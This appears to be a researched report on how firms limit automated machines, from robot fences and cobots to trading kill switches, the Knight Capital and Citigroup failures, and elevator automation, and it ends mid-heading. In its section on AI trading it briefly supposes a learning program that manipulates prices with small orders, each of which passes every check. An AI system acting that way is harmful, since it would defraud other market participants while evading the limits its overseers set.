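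On 25 January 1979, a one-ton machine that fetched parts from storage killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, people at the plant thought the machine was working too slowly, and its arm hit Williams in the head while he was getting a part from a storage bin. His family said in their lawsuit that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury took two and a half hours to order the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million.

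In the United States, workers' compensation laws generally prevent an injured worker's family from suing the employer, so families sue the machine's manufacturer, which paid in this case. The buyer therefore bore less of the loss than the verdict suggests, and the manufacturer bore more. That probably gave robot makers a reason to press for safeguards even where their customers were indifferent.

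In July 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. The plant had a safety fence that cut the robot's power when someone opened it, according to Poliverso's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood*. Urada climbed over the fence, so the power stayed on, and the arm pushed him into a grinding machine.

Two years later, Japan's government amended its safety ordinance to keep pace with industrial robots and classed some kinds of work with them as "dangerous or harmful", according to *Labor Law*, a survey of that year's legislation in the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law. The amended ordinance also required employers to put up a fence, or take an equivalent measure, wherever a working robot might hit someone.

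The Michigan factory had its rail and gate in 1984, two years before the first American robot standard. The gate had an interlock, a switch meant to stop the robot when the gate was opened. But CDC investigators found gaps at both ends of the barrier, one 32 inches wide and the other 19 inches. The operator either walked through a gap or climbed the rail, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole installed to restrict the arm's movement.

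So at least two factories fenced their robots before any rule specifically required it. This is some evidence of a market choice, but not very strong evidence, because both countries already had general rules about guarding dangerous machinery, and a manager might have put up a fence to comply. A few accident reports also can't show how common fences were. The gaps in Michigan suggest that a factory left to itself might buy a barrier without making sure it kept people out.

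The robot industry's trade association published the American standard, R15.06, in 1986. It was voluntary, but safety inspectors could use it as evidence of what a careful employer should do. The international standard, ISO 10218, followed in 1992. Its later editions set separate duties for the company that makes a robot and the company that builds it into a production line. Both standards allow alternatives to a steel fence, such as a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam.

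The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated earlier guidance on working without fences and added cybersecurity requirements. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". An arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can be dangerous when holding a blade, so a robot's safety has to be judged together with its task. In Europe, machine makers must meet legal safety requirements, and they usually show this by following a recognised standard. The robot's boundary is now largely a legal requirement there, even if factories had started to build fences on their own.

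Fences protect passers-by much better than they protect the people who work inside them. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. The standards require the robot to run differently when someone has to work near it. In manual reduced-speed mode, the arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second. The person inside holds a three-position switch. Squeezing it lightly lets the arm move, and letting go or clenching it in fright stops the arm. The robot is closely supervised during this work and runs unattended again once everyone has left and someone outside has restarted it.

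### Two ways to work without a fence

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm built to work near people without a fence. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first in 2008. In 2016 the standards body ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that covers two main methods for this kind of work.

One is to limit force, so that the arm can touch a person without injuring them. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* explains that the specification includes data for setting force limits that avoid pain or discomfort. The limits depend on the part of the body and the kind of contact. In the text published by Certifico, contact is "transient" if the person can recoil and "quasistatic" if the robot can clamp part of the body against something. For the chest, the suggested maximum is 140 newtons for quasistatic contact, about the weight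 of a 14-kilogram object, and twice that for transient contact. A heavy arm moving fast would easily exceed these limits, so force-limited robots are mostly light and slow.

The other method is to keep the robot and the person apart without a physical barrier. Sensors track where people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum gap is the protective separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066 calculates as

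*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ

Here *S*ₕ is how far the person can walk before the robot stops, usually assuming they walk straight towards it at 1.6 metres a second. *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before its brakes come on, and *S*ₛ is how far it travels while braking. *C* allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. *Z*d and *Z*ᵣ cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

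Suppose the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the arm brakes at a steady 2.5 metres per second squared, and the last three terms add up to 1 metre. The table compares a slow arm with a fast one.

| | Slow arm | Fast arm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Braking time | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Person's approach (*S*ₕ) | 0.48 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot's travel before braking (*S*ᵣ) | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
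| Robot's travel while braking (*S*ₛ) | 0.05 m | 0.80 m |
| Allowances (*C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ) | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.58 m** | **3.44 m** |

The fast arm needs more than twice the distance. About half of the increase is the extra distance a person can walk before the robot stops. If the arm can reach 1.5 metres in every direction, the area to keep clear grows from about 30 square metres to about 77, which is a lot of floor in a small workshop.

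Running the arm slowly saves the space but reduces output. For example, a fast arm with a 10-second cycle makes 360 parts an hour. If it spends 6 seconds of each cycle moving and 4 gripping, releasing or waiting, running it at a quarter of the speed lengthens the movement to 24 seconds and the cycle to 28, so output falls to about 129 parts an hour. If the arm slows down only when someone is near, and people are near it a tenth of the time, it makes about 337 parts an hour.

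Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe a system of this kind at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laser scanners measured where people were and how fast they were moving. The system used these measurements, along with the robot's position and speed, to calculate the safe distance, then stopped or restarted the robot without needing a person to decide. A robot without a fence therefore doesn't necessarily have a supervisor, since the people nearby may be busy with other work.

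A steel fence makes most of these calculations unnecessary. Because nobody can walk through it, it can stand just beyond the arm's reach, and the robot can run at full speed all day.

### What buyers of collaborative robots pay for

Cobots made up 4.8% of the 373,000 robots that factories installed in 2019, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) data reported in ProcessOnline's *World robot utilisation up 12%*. In 2023, they made up 10.5% of the 541,302 installed that year, according to the IFR's *How robots work alongside humans*.

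A later IFR presentation, *World Robotics 2025* (2025), shows cobot installations growing by 12%. Müller (2025), in *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, puts total robot installations in 2024 at 542,076, almost the same as the year before. If the 12% is growth from 2023 to 2024, cobots' share of all installations rose to just under 12%. Total installations passed 600,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, so another 12% rise in cobots that year would have left their share about the same.

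North American buyers seem keener on cobots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that cobots were 19.6% of the robots ordered there in 2025 but only 10.7% of the money spent. That works out to about $33,000 per cobot and $68,000 per other robot, before installation costs.

The reasons that sellers and customers give for the growth are mostly about convenience, rather than about supervising robots at close quarters. IFR points out that cobots are easy to program and often need no extra safety equipment, and that many do jobs that require no direct interaction with a person. The president of a small Japanese factory, a Kawasaki Robotics customer, had assumed that robots were only for large production lines because a small factory has no room for fences. The factory could install one only because that model worked without a fence.

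Some owners also leave cobots unattended. Ghirardello (2025), in *Collaboration as the Key to Navigating Transformation*, describes cobots working next to people by day and independently on night or weekend shifts. Ghirardello runs the European division of FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, and so has an interest in promoting cobots, but the claim is plausible because a force-limited arm is no more dangerous when nobody is nearby.

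Buyers have been fairly free to choose between the two kinds of limit for about a decade. Japan, for example, in practice required fences for all but very weak robots until 2013, when its labour ministry made clear that a stronger robot could work without one if a risk assessment found no danger. Most buyers worldwide still choose traditional robots, accepting a strict limit on where the robot can move in return for speed and strength. Cobot buyers accept less speed and strength to save space and money. Neither group could legally use a fast, heavy robot with no protection around it, so their purchases can't show how many would have chosen one.

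### Factories without people

If unattended robots are profitable, a factory might do without workers altogether. General Motors risked the most on this idea. Under Roger Smith, who ran the company from 1981 to 1990, it spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment, partly because it hoped robots would help it catch up with Japanese carmakers. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. *Rude Awakening* (1989), Maryann Keller's history of the company, describes painting robots there that sprayed each other.

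GM ran a plant in California jointly with Toyota, using fairly ordinary machinery and many workers from a GM factory that had closed. In *The Machine That Changed the World*, Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) found that the joint plant took 19 hours to assemble a car, against 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts, and had about a third as many defects. They also found that badly organised high-technology plants added about one technician or support worker for every assembly worker they removed.

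Tesla repeated part of this experience with its Model 3. Elon Musk wanted a highly automated factory, but production fell far behind schedule. One robot kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats it was supposed to lay on top of battery packs. Tesla tested cars without the mats, found no noticeable difference in noise, and removed both the mats and the robot. It also tore out a complicated network of conveyors. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". By the end of June, Tesla had reached its target of 5,000 cars a week with help from a new assembly line in a tent, where people did more of the work.

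GM and Tesla brought people back because the machines could not do the work well enough. Their retreats are good evidence against buying automation too early, but weak evidence of what either company would have done with robots that worked.

FANUC has run unattended machining at night in its own factories since the early 1980s. In 2003 *Business 2.0* reported that robots at one of its plants were building about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A FANUC executive said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. FANUC sells robots, so the plant is also an advertisement, and it makes a limited range of rigid metal products that its engineers can design to suit the machines. Still, FANUC dropped continuous supervision where it could, and it had to pay for any scrap itself.

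Reports of "dark factories" now come mostly from China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, by IFR's count. The electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can run around the clock with the lights off and make about 10 million phones a year. Engineers still maintain the machines. Companies have good reasons to exaggerate how few people work in these plants, and Chinese local governments have subsidised robots, so some of this demand comes from policy as much as from market choice.

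Factories without people are still unusual. Müller puts the world average in 2024 at 177 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 56 people. Many firms have unattended machines in a building full of workers doing other jobs.

### Toyota's machines that stop themselves

Toyota found that it could leave machines unattended if they stopped when something went wrong. The idea goes back to at least 1924, when Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the carmaker, completed an automatic loom that stopped when a thread broke. An ordinary loom would keep weaving faulty cloth until someone noticed, so it needed a person nearby. With the new loom, one worker could look after dozens of machines and go only to those that had stopped.

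The company calls this *jidoka*, which English writers often translate as "automation with a human touch". Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to develop Toyota's production methods, explained that a machine needs an operator only when something goes wrong. For example, a sensor on a machine tool might detect a missing part or a worn drill, stop the machine and light a lamp to call a worker.

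Automatic stops reduce the cost of supervision more than its benefit. If a worker costs $30 an hour and watches one machine, supervision costs $30 per machine-hour. If the same worker answers calls from 30 machines, it costs $1, and the firm still catches the faults that the sensors can detect. Toyota therefore had a commercial reason to install automatic stops, and no regulator had to require them. Trading firms also have automatic stops, though their losses can build up in seconds.

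Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area. Stopping the line is expensive, but so is fixing a defect later, and Toyota bears most of both costs.

*Jidoka* fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast better than any cockpit automation does. A buyer removed continuous supervision, kept a hard limit on the machine and made money by doing so. But the automatic stops work because a broken thread is easy to define and detect. A loom will not stop if it weaves perfect cloth in a pattern nobody wants, so someone further up the company has to notice.

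Somebody also has to understand the machine well enough to repair and improve it. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had taken some jobs back from robots and given them to people, including forging crankshafts by hand, so that they would learn the work properly. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, had joined Toyota when much of the work was still manual and worried that younger employees knew only how to feed parts into a machine. What they learned helped Toyota shorten its automated crankshaft line and cut waste by about 10%.

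## Algorithmic trading: no human in the loop, but limits and kill switches

In algorithmic trading, software decides at least some details of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. A pension fund might use it to sell a large holding in small pieces over a day. Market makers, firms that earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, use it to change thousands of prices when the market moves. A trading program that fails to stop can nearly bankrupt its owner in under an hour.

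### Why firms stopped approving each order

Exchanges commonly rank orders by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose news makes a share worth $20.05 while someone is still offering 1,000 of them at $20.00. The first buyer to respond can take all 1,000 and make $50, leaving nothing for the second. One firm's computer spots the offer in 0.1 milliseconds, but a trader then needs half a second to read and approve the order, which goes out after 500.1 milliseconds. A rival's computer takes 100 milliseconds, a thousand times as long, but gets the shares because nobody has to approve its order.

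The main cost of approval is losing the $50 trade to someone else, so Branwen's argument from speed is hard to dispute in this industry. Wages matter much less. Automated systems could already place more than 1,000 orders a second in 2010, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At half a second each, approving 1,000 orders a second would take 500 people working without a break. If each earned $50 an hour, they would cost $25,000 an hour, or less than a cent for each of the 3.6 million orders.

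Step-by-step approval has survived in some places where speed matters less. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. But its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) also notes that many firms rely on people to control the process, for example by having a trader authorise orders before they go to an exchange. Safety may not be the only motive, since ESMA expects some of these firms to argue that human approval exempts them from the rules on algorithmic trading, an argument it rejects.

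Speed also makes mistakes expensive. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic check on each order could stop this at the start, but a person watching a screen would probably react too late.

### The checks that some traders avoided

Only members can send orders directly to an exchange, so other traders go through a broker that is a member. The broker's computers can compare each order with a limit before passing it on, but that takes time. Before 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, with no check by the broker. The industry called this "naked access". It accounted for 38% of average daily US share trading, according to an SEC figure cited in the law firm Cadwalader's summary, *The SEC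 Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*.

Customers liked direct access because it was faster and cheaper and helped keep their strategies secret. The broker was legally responsible for every trade they made under its identity, so customers had less reason to accept a delay for the sake of safety.

Naked access is good evidence for Hendrycks's view that competition loosens limits. Checking every order slows a fast trader slightly each time, which a spending cap does not, and many traders who could avoid the delay did. The 38% probably overstates how much trading was unchecked, because some customers ran their own checks. But the SEC was concerned that brokers sometimes relied only on customers' assurances about those checks.

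### The flash crash and the Market Access Rule

The SEC proposed to ban naked access in January 2010. On 6 May, before it had made a final decision, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered, in what became known as the flash crash. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator that September traced part of the crash to a mutual fund company selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, which are contracts that follow the price of the whole market. The company's program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As frightened traders bought and sold more, the program sold faster. Economists still dispute how much that sale contributed to the crash.

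The program limited how fast it traded but not the prices it would accept. An automatic stop at the futures exchange helped by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

Many trading firms had also programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could work out what was happening. No rule specifically required these pauses, so they are a fairly good example of a limit that buyers chose. Pausing protected each firm's own money but made things worse for others, because when many firms paused at once, few traders were left to buy shares, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

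In November 2010 the SEC adopted its proposal with small changes as Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The rule banned naked access by requiring brokers to check orders before they reached an exchange and block any that looked mistaken or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker had to control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive had to certify every year that the controls complied with the rule. The main compliance date was 14 July 2011, but firms had until the end of that November to meet some requirements.

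### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

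In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that told the system which function to run. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, where setting the flag to "yes" still started Power Peg. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

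From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, another system sent Knight staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then processed 212 customer orders but kept sending small orders after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

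Some of the unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. At the average rate that morning, the firm's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in under a second, and they ended up more than 3,000 times that size. A working hard limit on that account might have greatly reduced the loss.

Knight relied on people to notice such problems. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed the firm's positions but not the limits on them, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. PMON gave no automatic warnings about the firm's financial exposure, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

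The technology staff then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The staff had the authority to override the system but did not understand what it was doing, and Knight had given them no clear instructions about when to disconnect it. More people watching PMON would probably not have helped much, because Knight's main problem was that nothing stopped the trading automatically.

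### What Knight had to do, and what it chose to do

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, but the firm still had no working way to stop faulty trading. Nasdaq had already disciplined another broker, Jefferies, under the rule in December 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the deadline and concluded that they were adequate. It mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

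Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. According to a footnote in the SEC's findings, one trading group's systems shut down certain strategies when they breached limits based on profit and loss. The footnote uses the present tense and dates from October 2013, so Knight may have added those shutdowns after the accident. A clearer example followed an error in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system to stop offering prices after making a trade, but did not check whether its other systems needed something similar.

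Knight's failure is hard to explain if buyers simply compare the cost of a safeguard with their own expected losses. Knight bore most of the loss itself. The SEC's $12 million penalty was small beside the $460 million it lost, and an automatic stop would have been cheap by comparison. But Knight hadn't noticed the gap in its safeguards, so it never weighed the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast relies on firms limiting machines whose mistakes they pay for, and firms can do that only if they can foresee the mistakes.

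The error also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones.

### Kill switches and price bands after Knight

US exchanges responded by offering their members kill switches. Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on Kill Switches to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* suggested that they may have hoped to avoid heavier legislation. BATS, then the third-largest US stock exchange, offered all its members free controls, according to Fox Business' *BATS rolls out free "kill switch" and other trading risk controls*. Members could set a maximum order size and cut off their own orders. After a software fault halted trading in Nasdaq shares for three hours, the exchanges and the SEC agreed in September 2013 on reforms that included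 a kill switch, according to the South China Morning Post's *US exchanges to create kill switches following Nasdaq outage*. Nasdaq's version would cut off a member that breached preset limits, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). In 2015, Nasdaq proposed another optional kill switch for its options market.

The exchanges' kill switches could have been a good test of demand, because they were optional and at least one exchange offered them for free. But figures on how many members turned them on are hard to find, and would be hard to interpret. Some members may have ignored the exchange's switch because they already had their own, and others may have used it to satisfy the Market Access Rule.

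Kill switches also offer only partial protection. An exchange's switch works only on that exchange, while a large firm trades on many. Stopping a program also does not undo its trades. After Knight stopped sending orders, it still had to get rid of billions of dollars of shares.

Regulators and exchanges also set limits for the whole market. Under the "limit up-limit down" plan, which began in 2013, US shares may trade only within a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Ninth Amendment* (2015) lists 13 exchanges as participants, so a trading firm could not easily escape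 the bands by moving its business elsewhere.

The bands would have done more to limit the damage from a flash crash than to limit Knight's loss, because they restrict the price of trades and not their number. A faulty program can still lose large sums by trading within the band.

European law requires trading firms to have their own kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This second requirement addresses a problem at Knight, where staff could see the trades but not their source.

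The requirement has applied since January 2018 and was still in force when ESMA published its briefing in February 2026. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The regulation also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on how many times a strategy may repeat before it shuts down. ESMA expects firms to check that the small orders an algorithm sends do not add up to more than the original order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

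### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, by contrast, a person approved a mistaken trade and machines stopped most of it. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the figure into the box for the number of units, which created a $444 billion sell order across 349 stocks.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next. The system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most of the warnings were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these. The rest were hard blocks, which stopped more than half of the order. A second window then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

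| Stage | Effect | Value still live |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the order | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stop $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Trader confirms the total | Stops nothing | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading algorithm's system | Block seven orders | $189 billion |
| Checks during trading | Suspend 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
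| Trader cancels the rest after 14 minutes | $1.4 billion already sold | None |

Automatic limits stopped about 94% of the order by value, but the rest still did harm. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Human monitoring failed almost completely. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the order.

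The trader therefore both caused the error and stopped it. The trader had time to do so because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. Knight's router had traded as fast as it could, so the firm's staff had much less chance to intervene.

Citigroup's approval step had become the kind of empty routine that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The total in the second window was more than 3,000 times too large, which a careful trader would surely have noticed. But people who see pop-ups all day get used to dismissing them, and a list of 711 warnings is almost unreadable.

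The missing safeguard was a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but its London desk had none. London did limit each stock in an order to $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million after the accident. Citigroup had also loosened another important control when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and failed to review whether the new setting was still suitable. That fits Hendrycks's prediction, though the regulators' account points more to neglect than to pressure from competitors.

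Like Knight, Citigroup was already under a mandate, because British rules required effective limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million. Both firms had good automatic stops in one part of the business but not in another, which suggests that they were willing to use such limits but careless about where they put them.

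### An experiment in which people could stop their robots

Real trading records rarely show who switched a program off, or why. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues studied this in a laboratory with 137 participants at two Australian universities. In 17 sessions, usually of eight people, participants traded an imaginary share for real money over 15 short periods. The share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents a period and was worthless at the end, so participants were told that its true value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. People playing this game still tend to push the price far above the true value before it crashes.

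In 13 of the sessions, participants could also use simple trading robots. One kind kept an offer open at a chosen price, and the other accepted attractive offers from others. Participants could trade by hand at the same time. The researchers varied whether people could stop a robot during a period and whether they had to use one.

| Group | Sessions | Robots started per period | Average gap between price and true value |
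|---|---|---|---|
| Manual trading only | 4 | None | $1.79 |
| Robots optional, can be stopped | 7 | 11.2 | $1.72 |
| Robots optional, cannot be stopped | 3 | 4.7 | $2.09 |
| Penalty for not using a robot, cannot be stopped | 3 | 8.0 | $1.61 |

The researchers had expected robots to bring prices closer to the true value, because people would have to think ahead before choosing one, but they found no significant difference between the groups. Sudden price jumps and crashes were significantly more common than in manual trading only in the group that had to use robots. Neither that group nor the third could stop its robots, but the third had no significant increase. Being forced to use robots therefore seems a likelier cause than being unable to stop them, though the evidence is weak because each group had only three sessions.

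Participants who could stop their robots did so often, starting 11.2 and stopping 9.4 in an average period. People started fewer than half as many when they could not stop them. Some of that difference arises because a robot that someone stops and restarts counts twice, but it still fits the idea that people are more willing to use a machine they can turn off.

Asparouhova and colleagues also found that, among people who placed similar numbers of orders, those who started more robots earned more, while those who left a larger share of their orders to robots earned less. The best results came from combining robots with manual trading. Skilled traders may have been better at choosing when to use a robot, so the result does not prove that human involvement caused the higher earnings. The robots were simple and did not trade much more often than people did. In a market where microseconds matter,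 a person who stepped in as often as these participants would usually act too late.

### AI trading systems and their limits

Machine-learning systems can find patterns in market data that no programmer wrote down, and some keep changing as they learn. ESMA's 2026 briefing is the best source of recent evidence on how firms limit these systems. It is non-binding (ESMA, 2026) and mainly covers what supervisors expect, so it provides little evidence of what firms would choose on their own.

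ESMA is concerned that many small adjustments can gradually turn a tested system into an untested one. It therefore treats retraining a machine-learning component as a significant change, after which firms must test the system again. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which could be hard to do for a large neural network. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's permission.

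The briefing is stricter about hard limits than about human approval. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting an order. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as retyping the order. Citigroup's trader might well have caught the mistake while retyping.

ESMA drew partly on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU. The review found that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The controls had been compulsory for about six years by then. In Britain, the FCA published a review of several firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*.

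The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the law's strictest duties do not apply to it. Older trading rules still cover AI systems, and they limit a system's actions regardless of how it reaches its decisions. A program that learns to "make money" has an open-ended goal, but it can act only by sending orders, and a hard block can reject any order that is too large or too far from the market price. Advertisers use spending caps in a similar way.

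Such limits work well against a program that trades too much, but much less well against one that learns to manipulate prices with small, ordinary-looking orders that would each pass every check. EU rules therefore also require trading firms to run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation.

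## Elevators and telephone exchanges: operators removed altogether

Elevators and telephone exchanges are the clearest cases of buyers choosing unattended machines. Building owners and telephone companies got rid of almost all their operators, while airlines kept two pilots and trading firms still employ people to watch their software. Inventors had designed push-button elevators and automatic telephone switches by the early 1890s, but operators were still common in the 1950s.

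### What an elevator operator did

The operator of an early passenger elevator set its direction and speed with a switch in the car, slowed it at the right moment to stop level with the landing, and opened and closed the doors by hand. The operator also decided which waiting passengers to collect and when the car was too full to take more. In a large building, a supervisor called a starter told each operator when to leave, so that the cars did not all travel together.

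*The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes how Otis and other manufacturers automated most of these tasks. The 1948 date below comes from Stephen Nichols, an elevator engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog.

| Operator's task | What replaced it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the right floor | Floor buttons and a floor controller | Late 1890s |
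| Checking the doors before moving | Contacts that cut the power while a door was open | Late 1890s |
| Stopping level with the landing | Automatic levelling | Early 1920s |
| Choosing which calls to answer | Collective control | Mid-1920s |
| Opening and closing the doors | Powered doors, then automatic ones | 1920s, then 1948 |
| Spacing out the cars | Automatic dispatching | About 1950 |

The floor controller was a drum connected to the motor by a chain, so it turned as the car moved. Each floor had its own electrical contact, and the drum's position determined when the circuit stopped the car. The controller's inventor, Otis engineer John Ihlder, also made it slow the car before each stop, because a car's momentum varied with its load, according to Elevator World.

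### Fifty years from push buttons to office towers

In 1886 a Boston engineer, John Clark, applied for a patent on an elevator with two push buttons, but the user had to hold one down until the car arrived. An 1891 design needed only one push, according to Elevator World. Otis sold push-button elevators for private houses from 1898 and described them in its brochure as "so simple a child can operate the car with entire safety."

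These elevators answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until the trip ended. The wait was acceptable for a family but too long in an office tower. For example, if each trip carries one passenger and takes a minute, the car moves 60 people an hour. If an operator collects ten people on each three-minute trip, it moves 200.

Collective control, which Otis engineers developed by 1925, let an elevator car store every call and pick up passengers going the same way. A car going down from the eighth floor would stop at the fifth and third if people there were waiting to go down. Otis designed versions with and without an operator. In the version without one, passengers had to work the doors by hand, and owners did not usually install it in busy buildings. Gray suggests that powered doors may have seemed unsafe with no operator present. Otis's design for large buildings kept a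 panel of switches for an operator, which Elevator World attributes to the inventors' reluctance to remove the operator completely.

Owners could also buy "dual control", which let them employ an operator for the morning, midday and evening rushes, when the machine could not cope alone, and switch to push buttons for the rest of the day. Wages gave owners a good reason to do without operators. In 1927 a speaker from Otis told a convention of building owners that two elevators running day and night would need four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year.

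Few owners had a chance to go further in the next two decades. The Depression stopped most office construction, and the Second World War nearly stopped elevator development, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021), a history by the engineering society that publishes the main US elevator code.

The first new office building with self-service elevators opened in Dallas in 1950, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an Otis system in Evanston, Illinois, which Otis said was the first to make self-service practical in busy offices. The system made as many up trips as possible in the morning and concentrated on down trips at closing time. It cost 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators. If two ordinary elevators cost $100,000, self-service would add $2,500, which the owner would recover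 in saved wages in under eight months, even at 1927 pay rates.

The number of operators in New York then fell quickly, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union president in a news report republished by Realtime1960s (1963).

### Did the 1945 strike change passengers' minds?

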